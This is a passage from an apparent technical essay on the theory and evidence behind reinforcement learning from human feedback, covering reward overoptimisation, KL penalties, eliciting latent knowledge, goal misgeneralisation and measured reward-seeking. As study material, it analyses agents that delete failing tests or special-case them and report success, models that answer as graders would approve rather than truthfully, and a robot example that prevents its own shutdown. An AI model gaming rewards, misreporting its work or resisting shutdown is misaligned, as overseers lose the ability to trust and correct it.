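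For tasks with checkable answers, developers have gone back to writing the reward themselves. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains a model on maths problems with a reward of 1 if a program confirms the final answer and 0 if it doesn't. Scoring rubrics are a looser version: a person writes the criteria and a model usually applies them. An automatic reward works well for arithmetic, where a correct final answer is most of what anyone wants, but less well for the invoice bug, because the special-case line also passes the test. The developer could add more invoices to the test, see what the agent does next, and adjust the test again.

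## What the training guarantees about behaviour

The fourth premise is that a policy fitted to human feedback acts as intended in new situations. Part of this question is mathematical. If the evaluators answer honestly, training runs smoothly, and the reward model predicts new comparisons well, theorems limit how far the policy can fall short of the best one. But the limits depend on how the evaluators choose between answers and which answers they compared.

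### A guarantee and its conditions

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves one of the clearest positive results, for a system that gives one answer to each prompt. The paper assumes that evaluators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the answer, and that the developer knows the features but not the weights. For the invoice bug, the features might include whether the program runs, how long the answer is and whether it changes the test file.

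If the comparisons provide some information about every feature, then after $n$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's regret is at most

$$\frac{C\,\kappa}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $C$ is a fixed constant, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

The factor $\kappa$ measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's answers. If only one comparison in a hundred pairs an answer that changes the test file with one that doesn't, that feature contributes roughly ten times as much to $\kappa$ as it would if every comparison did.

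The factor $\gamma$ depends on how large rewards can be. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, $1/\gamma$ is about 5, but if they lie between −5 and 5, it is about 150. The developer then needs almost 900 times as many comparisons for the same bound, because comparisons give less information about the size of a gap when evaluators hardly ever err.

The guarantee applies only to a *pessimistic* policy, which judges each option by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. Suppose the repair beat the special-case line in 880 of 1,000 comparisons, while a complete rewrite of the billing system was compared only once, with the repair, and won. The reward model that best fits these data gives the rewrite the highest score, so a policy that maximises the score always rewrites the billing system. A pessimistic policy would choose the repair, because one comparison is too little evidence to rule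 out a low reward for the rewrite.

Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the best-fit method has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one. In the same case, the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows. They regard InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a practical form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near answers the data cover.

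The theorem covers new prompts only if they come from the same source as the training prompts. It also assumes that the developer knows the reward model's features in advance, which doesn't hold for real reward models because they learn their own.

### Small average error, large regret

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on typical answers from the reference policy. Training then searches for the highest-scoring answers, which may be very atypical.

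Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers deletes the failing test and reports success. This answer is worth 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the reward model scores it 1. The model scores every other answer correctly, including 0.9 for repairing the code. It looks very accurate, because its average squared error is only 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.01. But a policy that maximises the model's score deletes the test every time, so its regret is 0.9, the value lost by not repairing the code.

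Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this problem in general. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical error under the reference policy, meaning the square root of its average squared error. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$\text{average error under } \pi \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the average of $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over the answers that $\pi$ gives. A policy that always writes the repair, which has a reference probability of 0.2, has a $C$ of 5, so its average error is at most 0.022. A policy that always deletes the test has a $C$ of 10,000. Its average error can be as high as 1, and in this example it is.

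A better algorithm can't remove the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method that uses only the reference policy and the reward model, there are true rewards for which it falls short of some better policy by at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is the better policy's coverage. With the numbers above, this bound is a quarter of the whole scale. A rare answer may score highly because it is the best available or because the reward model is wrong, and the method has no way to distinguish the two cases.

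They also study best-of-N, in which the reference policy writes $N$ drafts and the reward model picks one. With 20 drafts of the invoice fix, the reward model picks the repair 99 percent of the time. With 10,000 drafts, at least one will probably delete the test, and the reward model picks the repair only 37 percent of the time. In experiments on school maths problems, accuracy likewise rose with the number of drafts and then fell.

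Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with one based on *chi-squared divergence*, which here equals half of $C(\pi)-1$. A policy that always deletes the test has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 5,000. If that answer were ten times rarer, the KL divergence would rise by only 2.3 nats, while the chi-squared divergence would rise tenfold. The new penalty gives a guarantee that holds however many drafts the system considers, but it penalises rare answers just as heavily when they are excellent as when they are bad.

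### More optimisation, worse answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how answers get worse as a policy optimises a learned reward. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised policies against these. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the larger model's score peaked and then fell. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

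The stand-in's score followed simple formulas. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gain is

$$d(\alpha-\beta d)\ \text{ for best-of-N}, \qquad d(\alpha-\beta\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ describes how fast the errors take over. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-N gain peaks at 6.25 nats and falls to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

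If the reward model's errors were independent of an answer's quality and followed a bell curve, part of every gain in the score it gives would be illusory, but the true score would still rise. The fall in the true score therefore requires errors with some other pattern, such as large errors on unusual answers.

In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

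Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model, as in He and colleagues' experiment with DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise forum posts. They used DPO, IPO and a third method that also trains the policy directly on comparisons, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. As policies moved further from the reference, their win rates generally rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. With a weak penalty, policies often performed best after training on a quarter of the data. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or no decline under IPO.

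The policies partly exploited a preference for longer answers, and the smaller models did so more. But correcting for length didn't stop the decline. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward again predicted answer quality poorly.

More comparisons help, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that no policy can improve on the reference by more than

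$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

on average, where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, the limit set by the data is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by 37 percent. The formula also suggests a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$ nats, beyond which moving further brings little benefit and risks over-optimisation.

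Aouad and colleagues used labels from a reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of human labels. The best true score grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, even when the labels contained realistic errors. For the smallest reward models, $\log M$ itself fitted about as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. The researchers selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers instead of training a new policy.

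Developers can also collect feedback on the policy's new answers and use it to retrain the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain. There is also no single safe distance from the reference policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a method without a KL penalty. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without immediate collapse, while a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at a similar KL divergence.

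### What staying close to the reference policy buys

A limit on KL divergence does restrict how often a policy can do something harmful. If an act has probability $q$ under the reference policy and $p$ under the trained policy, the KL divergence is at least

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the highest probability that each budget allows:

| KL budget | Act with a reference probability of one in a million | Act with a reference probability of one in a billion |
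|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% |

With a budget of 1 nat, an act with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy could have almost a one-in-ten chance after training. A budget of 0.01 nats would still allow about 1,600 harmful conversations in a million, compared with about one under the reference policy. If the act were a thousand times rarer under the reference policy, the limit at 1 nat would fall by less than half.

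These are upper limits, and training moves a policy towards a harmful act only if the act earns more reward. But real budgets can be large. Even a small average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer.

The limit also doesn't help if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes between *light-tailed* errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with size, and *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly. For a heavy-tailed example, suppose the reference policy gives an answer that the reward model overrates by $X$ points with probability $1/X^2$. An answer overrated by 1,000 points then has a probability of one in a million. If training raises this to 1 percent, the average reward rises by about 10 points, which uses 0.08 nats of the limit. An answer overrated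 by a million points has a probability of one in a trillion. Raising this to one in 100,000 also adds about 10 points, but uses only 0.00015 nats.

The policy can therefore score much higher while behaving almost exactly as before. If the probability were $e^{-X}$ instead, each of these changes would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence but are no more useful than the reference policy. Training may not find such policies, and developers can rule out this particular failure by capping the reward. A cap wouldn't have helped with the deleted test, whose score was within the normal range.

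They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true worth, and true worth has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the true worth of the policy's answers grow without limit. The scores of the two reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for meaningless text with extreme scores, but a policy that used their best find 1 percent of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points for 13 nats of divergence from the original model. They doubt that errors are independent of true worth in practice, so the proof doesn't explain why preference training has worked as well as it has.

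### When the reference policy is an imitation

The table above takes the reference probability as given. In practice, the reference policy is a network trained to imitate people, and it must estimate how likely they are to do things absent from its training data. A trusted developer might never delete customer records, while the imitation does so once in a thousand conversations. A trained policy that copies the imitation exactly then has zero KL divergence from the imitation but infinite KL divergence from the developer, because it sometimes does something the developer never does.

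Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested how much this matters. They used Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text, both as the reference policy and to write a student's side of a conversation. The trained policy wrote the teacher's side and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Its KL budget for the whole conversation was 10 or 20 nats.

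With the 20-nat budget, the teacher learned to stay silent. The student then also stayed silent, which counted as neutral and reliably earned half the maximum reward. The policy used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. A judging model rated the original Mixtral's teaching better than the trained policy's 89 percent of the time with the 20-nat budget and 85 percent with the 10-nat budget.

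A policy within 10 nats of the reference can do something in every conversation that the reference does in only about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent with a friendly student even that often. If they are right, the policy stayed within 10 nats of the reference, which imitates teachers, but moved more than 10 nats from real teachers.

The same paper also proves a result about an idealised predictor whose hypotheses include every computable explanation of its data. In an unprecedented situation, such a predictor still assigns some probability to people switching to a simple new behaviour. A policy can therefore adopt such a behaviour and get almost the maximum reward with only a modest KL divergence from the predictor. The divergence required grows extremely slowly with more training data. Real networks aren't ideal predictors, and the silent teacher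 illustrates only part of the argument.

### Asking for help when unsure

An imitator could avoid guessing by asking the person what to do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives an algorithm for this. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the person and updates their probabilities each time it sees the person act. At each step, it considers only the most probable models. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the person.

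Suppose three leading models predict what a trusted programmer would do about the invoice bug:

| | Repair | Special-case line | Delete the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Model C | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Imitator | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The imitator asks for help the remaining 30 percent of the time. It never adds the special-case line or deletes the test on its own, because at least one leading model predicts that the programmer wouldn't.

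If the true model of the person is on the list with initial probability $w$, it stays a leading model forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $\alpha$ is the threshold for counting as a leading model. If $w$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.0001, that probability is at least 99 percent. The imitator also asks for help less and less often. In a simulation with about half a million possible models, it asked about 490 times in roughly 33,000 steps.

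Under another theorem, events that are very unlikely when the person acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts, but the bound is weak. With the values above and three possible actions, it gives no information, even for a single step, unless the event's probability under the person starts with about 84,000 zeros after the decimal point. The theorem does still guarantee that the imitator never does anything the person would never do, as long as the true model stays among the leaders.

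The 2024 paper uses this cautious imitator as the reference policy, which solves the problem with the silent teacher. The imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something, again provided the true model stays among the leaders. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person. An act the person would never do stays impossible, but one the person does once in a million times could still become common, as in the table of KL budgets.

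Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator at the scale of a language model. A list of models sure to include the true one would be enormous, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend substituting a small set of networks where a mistake could be catastrophic. The method also needs a person available to answer, and it limits how far the system can go beyond what that person would do.

### The cost of agreement and the failures that samples miss

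These bounds take one standard of good behaviour as given. But the invoice agent serves four parties, from the developer to the customers, who may want different things. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication it takes to bring such parties together. In this model, $N$ people and AI systems exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of each of $M$ objectives differ by at most $\varepsilon$. In some cases they need at least on the order of

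$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, however intelligent they are. The agent and the four parties make five, and adding five more would quadruple the cost.

That growth is manageable for computers, although people would find it tedious. Nayebi's argument that nobody can encode "all human values" depends on the list of objectives being enormous. For a narrower class of procedures, in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, the bound becomes

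$$M N^2\,(D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon))$$

where $D$ is the number of possible situations and $\nu$ measures how different the parties' initial beliefs are. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a company's software already give more than a million situations, and forty give more than a trillion. Nayebi also proves that ideal reasoners can always reach agreement eventually, in a number of messages that grows with $D$ too.

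Rare situations cause a separate difficulty. If two parties' beliefs differ by $\nu$, a procedure that learns from random samples can need at least on the order of $1/\nu$ samples before it begins. For example, if a harmful situation comes up once in a million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 has a 90 percent chance of missing it. A developer would need about three million conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

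Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward, is "globally inevitable" when the range of situations is large. The theorems seem to support only the weaker claim that any such sampling procedure will miss some cases. A missed case causes harm only if the policy encounters it and behaves badly, and the theorems don't show that this will happen.

Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values and concentrating oversight on the situations where safety matters most, which is sound advice either way. If developers can construct 1,000 prompts that each have a 1 percent chance of triggering the failure, they will almost certainly see it, but to write those prompts they must first think of the kind of situation that causes it.

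| Guarantee | Assumptions | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ (Zhu and colleagues) | Bradley–Terry choices, known features, good coverage and a pessimistic policy | Prompts from a different source, and features that the comparisons seldom vary |
| Average error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ (Huang and colleagues) | Small average error under the reference policy | Answers that the reference policy rarely gives |
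| True worth can grow as the penalty weakens (Kwa and colleagues) | Light-tailed errors that are independent of true worth, which has no upper limit | Errors that depend on the quality of the answer |
| A one-in-a-million act stays below 9.5 percent | A KL divergence of at most 1 nat, and a correct reference probability | Harm across many conversations, and acts that the reference policy wrongly considers plausible |
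| The policy stays as close to a trusted person as to the imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | The true model of the person stays among the leading models, and the person is available to help | A practical algorithm, and harm that the person might do |
| The parties eventually agree on every objective to within $\varepsilon$ (Nayebi) | Ideal reasoners and a finite number of situations | Whether they can afford the communication, and whether what they agree on is right |

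## Doing what is intended versus doing what the evaluator approves

A policy can score near the maximum in training and still behave badly when the situation changes, as with the coding agent that repairs bugs only where someone is likely to read the code. Many policies can fit the same feedback, so the fourth premise also depends on which of them training tends to produce.

In 2021 Paul Christiano illustrated the problem with the example of an AI system that learns both to do a task, such as making money for its owner, and to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired the owner 1,000 dollars. Developers train its answers on questions that people can answer reliably. They hope that whatever the system knows and uses in its task will also appear in its answers. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when asked.

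The policy that the developers want, which Christiano calls the *intended policy*, answers every question honestly and as well as it can. The *instrumental policy* gives whatever answers score well in training, for example by predicting what a person would say, so it is honest only as long as honest answers score well.

Both policies give the same answers to the training questions. Suppose the system later works out that someone is blackmailing Alice, but the evidence people can see suggests she was repaying a loan. The intended policy reports the blackmail, while the instrumental policy reports the loan because a person would have given that answer.

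Philosophers have long known that a finite set of examples fits many rules. In 1955 Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before some future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first seen after that date. Saul Kripke, in his 1982 reading of Wittgenstein, imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57, and asked what makes it true that this person meant addition rather than a rule that gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. The instrumental policy is harder to dismiss as contrived than these rules are, because the training data record what evaluators approved.

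### When the feedback contains mistakes

If evaluators never made mistakes, both policies would fit the feedback equally well. Only predictable mistakes can favour the instrumental policy, because neither policy can predict when an evaluator will click the wrong button at random. For example, if evaluators approve every report that the tests pass, even false ones, a policy that predicts approval will fit their judgements better than one that repairs the code.

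Even rare mistakes in the training answers can eventually favor a policy that predicts what people will say over one that answers honestly. Suppose people answer yes-or-no training questions and get one in a hundred wrong in a predictable way. A policy that perfectly predicts people's answers will match all of them, while an honest policy can at best assume that each answer has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. By the usual measure of fit, the honest policy does worse by about 0.08 bits per answer, where a bit is the information in one evenly balanced yes-or-no choice. If honesty started 9,000 bits ahead because it was simpler for the network to learn, it would lose that lead after about 111,000 answers.

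Christiano concluded that if developers keep collecting data without correcting or ignoring the mistakes in it, training will eventually produce the instrumental policy, however strongly the network initially favoured the intended one. Real training stops after a finite amount of data, and developers can remove some of the mistakes. The argument therefore identifies a pressure towards the instrumental policy but doesn't show that today's models have learned it.

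### Which policy is easier to learn

If the evaluator makes no mistakes, the outcome depends on whether the network more easily learns to do what is intended or what the evaluator approves. Christiano reported in 2021 that many of the optimists he had talked to expected sufficiently capable models to generalise in the intended way. Their intuition is reasonable, since answering a question seems simpler than modelling a person who answers it.

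However, a system that makes money for its owner probably has to predict people anyway, and it only has to reuse those predictions to follow the instrumental policy. Answering honestly also requires translating its internal picture of the world into ordinary language, which may take a lot of detail.

Christiano illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose it takes a trillion bits to describe the system's model of the world, plus either 1,000 more to use that model to predict people's answers or 10,000 more to translate it honestly. If training favours shorter descriptions, it will produce the policy that predicts people's answers.

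Christiano proposed a way to remove this advantage. The system would first learn both ways of answering, along with part of its model of the world, but nothing about how people answer questions. Describing both ways of answering takes 11,000 bits. The system would then fill in the rest, including its model of people, on the condition that the two ways of answering agree on the training questions. Very few possible models of people use language correctly, so this condition settles much of what the system would otherwise have to specify about them. Christiano estimated that this saves 10,000 bits. The total description is then 1,000 bits longer than the model of the world, the same as for predicting people alone.

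To break this tie, evaluators would check some questions more carefully. They would use extra recordings, more witnesses and help from other AI systems to find questions that people ordinarily get wrong, then train the system on the corrected answers. This would rule out a policy that predicts people's ordinary answers. A policy that predicts the results of the careful process would still fit the training data, but Christiano hoped that describing it would take 2,000 bits, 1,000 more than the honest system.

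He was reasonably optimistic that some approach could deal with both mistakes and the reuse of predictions about people. But he called his assumptions "somewhat heroic" and doubted the details would hold up. Nobody has measured the relevant numbers for a real network, and with other plausible numbers, training would favor the instrumental policy.

He soon described a case that this method doesn't seem to handle. An AI system may not think in terms of trees or people, so it has to convert its own concepts into human ones before it can answer. The easiest way might be to work out what a camera would show and then conclude what a person would conclude from the picture. Such a system would wrongly say that the robot hand from the 2017 experiments had grasped the object. It would do this even if it had no other reason to predict people, because the shortcut doesn't require learning how its concepts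 correspond to human ones.

Christiano was less worried about facts that have no human equivalent. Suppose a system's model of the world includes tiny machines that people have no words for. He argued that these machines matter to people only if they have consequences people understand, such as making someone ill, and that an honest system could report those consequences.

### The diamond and the camera

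Christiano's research organisation, the Alignment Research Center, held a public contest on the problem in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* describes the submissions. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows.

In the contest's main example, a camera films a diamond. One network, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show. Another, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. Developers want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which reports the predictor's information about the diamond. They may instead get a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of it, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

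The organisers received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. For each approach, they looked for a counterexample, meaning a conceivable case in which the training would still produce a bad reporter.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The simulator gives the same answers whenever the pictures are the same | A reporter chooses at random among the events that would fit the picture |
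| Reward answers that help another AI system do a task | Honest answers contain useful information about the world | A reporter passes on extra information through its choice of words |
| Penalise large changes in the answers after small changes in the predictor's state | If a thief puts up a screen faster and faster, the simulator's answer flips once the camera misses it | A predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
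| Penalise using many parts of the predictor's state | The translator and the simulator need different parts | Working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer parts than working out what is true |

The Alignment Research Center gave 32 prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples it had listed by then. It also found counterexamples to the winning proposals, but some of these counterexamples required further pessimistic assumptions, such as that a reporter can efficiently hide information in its answers about things nobody can observe.

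This is a demanding standard, because a proposal fails if anyone can imagine a network that defeats it. The contest therefore gives developers little reason to trust any of these methods on their own, but it doesn't show that ordinary training usually produces a simulator. More recent research has studied that question in models that companies have trained.

### The coin at the end of the level

Training can also produce the wrong aim even when the feedback contains no mistakes. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. By default, the character starts at the left end of the level and the coin is at the right. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on the game by two earlier teams, one led by Lauro Langosco and the other by Rohin Shah.

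In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin at the end of a game level. The trained agent played well, but when they moved the coin, it ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. It could still deal with enemies and obstacles. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that a policy remains competent but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

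The boat race score rewarded the wrong thing, whereas the reward in CoinRun was correct every time, but running to the right end always earned the same amount as collecting the coin. Agents trained on levels with the coin in many different places did learn to collect it, so more varied training can remove this kind of ambiguity, as long as someone thinks to vary the relevant feature.

The running agent doesn't fit either of Christiano's categories. It wasn't trying to get the coin, and it wasn't predicting what would earn approval, since running past the coin would have lost it the reward. A coding agent could make the same kind of error. If every failing test in training came from a bug in the tax calculation, the agent might learn to edit the tax calculation whenever a test fails. That agent would be easier to catch than one following the instrumental policy, because it would fail even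 while people were watching.

### When a policy intends something

A neural network has no list of its aims that anyone can consult to confirm that the first agent was trying to reach the end of the level, as it seemed to be. Ward and colleagues propose a definition of intention under which, roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome already guaranteed.

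In one example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow. Suppose growth is worth 5 to her and the act of watering is worth −1, so she gets 4 if she waters and 0 if she does nothing. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would get 5 by doing nothing. She would have no reason to water them, so she intended the growth. Watering also makes the path wet. If the path were certain to be wet anyway, she would still get 0 by doing nothing, so she would still water the plants. She therefore didn't intend the wet path.

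The central condition is

$$\text{average } U \text{ under } \pi \;\le\; \text{average } U \text{ under } \hat\pi, \text{ with the outcome fixed}$$

where $U$ is the agent's utility, $\pi$ is the policy it follows and $\hat\pi$ is some alternative. The outcome is fixed at the value it would have had under $\pi$. Sometimes an agent acts for several reasons that wouldn't be enough individually, as when someone gives to charity to help people, look good and save tax. The full definition therefore lets observers fix several outcomes together, but only as many as they need, so that side effects don't count.

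An agent also intends outcomes that are only a means to something else. If a robot can fetch coffee only by obtaining beans, running the espresso machine and preventing people from switching the robot off, it intends all three. Similarly, a policy that seeks the evaluator's approval only as a step towards another goal still intends to get that approval.

Since nobody can read a network's utilities and beliefs directly, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition of intention. Observers change the environment to guarantee an outcome. If the policy then acts differently, it intended that outcome.

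In CoinRun, researchers can nearly guarantee that the agent gets the coin by putting it directly in front of the agent. The agent from the original training still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin can't have been its reason for going there. The agent from the varied training no longer went there, so it had intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a full check would cover every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which isn't feasible.

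The developer could test whether the invoice agent works for correct invoices or for approval by guaranteeing each outcome in turn. In the first test, another programmer has already made sure the invoices will be correct. In the second, the evaluator has promised to approve whatever the agent does. An agent that works only for correct invoices would stop in the first test and continue in the second, while one that works only for approval would do the reverse. Both tests assume that the agent understands and believes the guarantee.

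Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural version agrees with the original one if the policy chooses the best action after every possible change to the environment, and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains. No trained network meets this standard exactly. Applied loosely, the behavioural version attributes intent to almost anything that reacts to its surroundings. For example, a thermostat that turns off the heating after someone lights a fire would count as intending to warm the room.

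They also tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin for people who aren't allergic to it. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance, which seems right.

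Another result seems wrong. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the added sentence drew its attention to the text's subject. Telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed also gives it new information, which may change its behaviour.

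The definition is still useful because it turns a claim about a policy's intentions into a prediction about what the policy would do. But Kripke's problem remains, since observers can test only a finite number of changes and a policy might react differently to one they haven't tested.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A policy is *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the evaluator rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. The agent playing CoastRunners hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A language model, by contrast, might do what the developer wants and still be reward-seeking, for example if it decides against hard-coding the answer to a test because a grader would probably notice.

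Varying the levels in CoinRun taught the agent to collect the coin, because running right no longer worked. But working out what the grader will approve is useful in almost any environment that has a grader. More variety could therefore remove unintended policies like running right while encouraging policies that seek the grader's approval.

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, examines this possibility using a simple mathematical model. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Whichever kind earns more reward becomes more common, and each kind improves faster the more often the model uses it. Puria (2026) explains in *Puria's Shortform* that, in this framework, reward makes a behaviour more skilful and strengthens the motivation behind it, and that both effects spread to similar tasks.

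With enough practice, a model could earn a perfect score either by doing the task as intended or by seeking reward. Which approach it ends up with therefore depends on what happens before the two become equally good. On a single task, reward-seeking can take over if it starts out more successful and the intended approach is slow to catch up. It can also take over without an early lead if it improves much faster.

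Training on more tasks can determine whether a habit of reasoning about reward takes over. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at one task before its ordinary skill catches up, and it reasons about reward in 1 percent of them, or 100 times. If the habit needs 500 uses to take over, it is 400 short. If each use on a different task counts for a tenth as much, 40 more similar tasks make up the difference. If the habit starts out ten times rarer, it takes 490 more tasks instead of 40.

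The essay's simulations also show that more varied training can offset a lower initial chance of reward-seeking. Each tenfold drop in that chance multiplies the variety needed to offset it by roughly the same factor.

These results assume that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does. *Physics of RL* also assumes that practising one kind of attempt never improves the other, that effects from different tasks add together, and that reward-seeking is a single quantity. It calls some of these assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on language models trained for the purpose.

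Readers of the essay raised other doubts. One pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. That reader also argued that if reasoning about reward only adds to the skill each task requires, it is extra work, and training should favour improving the skill directly. Another thought that motivations specific to a context might make the best strategies easier to find. If they are right, more varied training could produce generally useful skills and little reward-seeking.

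Geodesic, a research group that studies models before their main reinforcement learning, uses a similar simple model to show that the strategies a system tries early can also determine which solution it learns. A developer might therefore influence the result by training a model to approach tasks as intended before reinforcement learning begins.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, even if total computation stays the same. For example, if 10,000 attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, a trick that works on only one task can be practised in 100 attempts,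 while a general habit can be practised in all 10,000.

The researchers tested the framework on several training set-ups, which supports it more strongly than a simulation alone could. But the prediction still depends on reward-seeking being useful across the relevant tasks. If an honest attempt at the task earns just as much reward, the same argument would favour a general habit of doing what the user asked.

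OpenAI has some evidence for this more hopeful possibility. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare in realistic conversations about health, law and other subjects. The good behaviour appeared to extend beyond the training situations. However, a reward-seeking model would also behave well in new situations if it expected someone to grade it, so good behaviour on tests isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

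Training could also select motivations other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some related motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model might care about whatever makes training preserve its behaviour, and value reward only because it usually has that effect. It would act like a reward-seeker as long as reward continued to have that effect.

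Evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that an OpenAI model sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. In December 2026 Meinke, who worked on that study, wrote that models had become "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Two days earlier, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) had reported that the effect didn't appear in Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the effect, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original finding.

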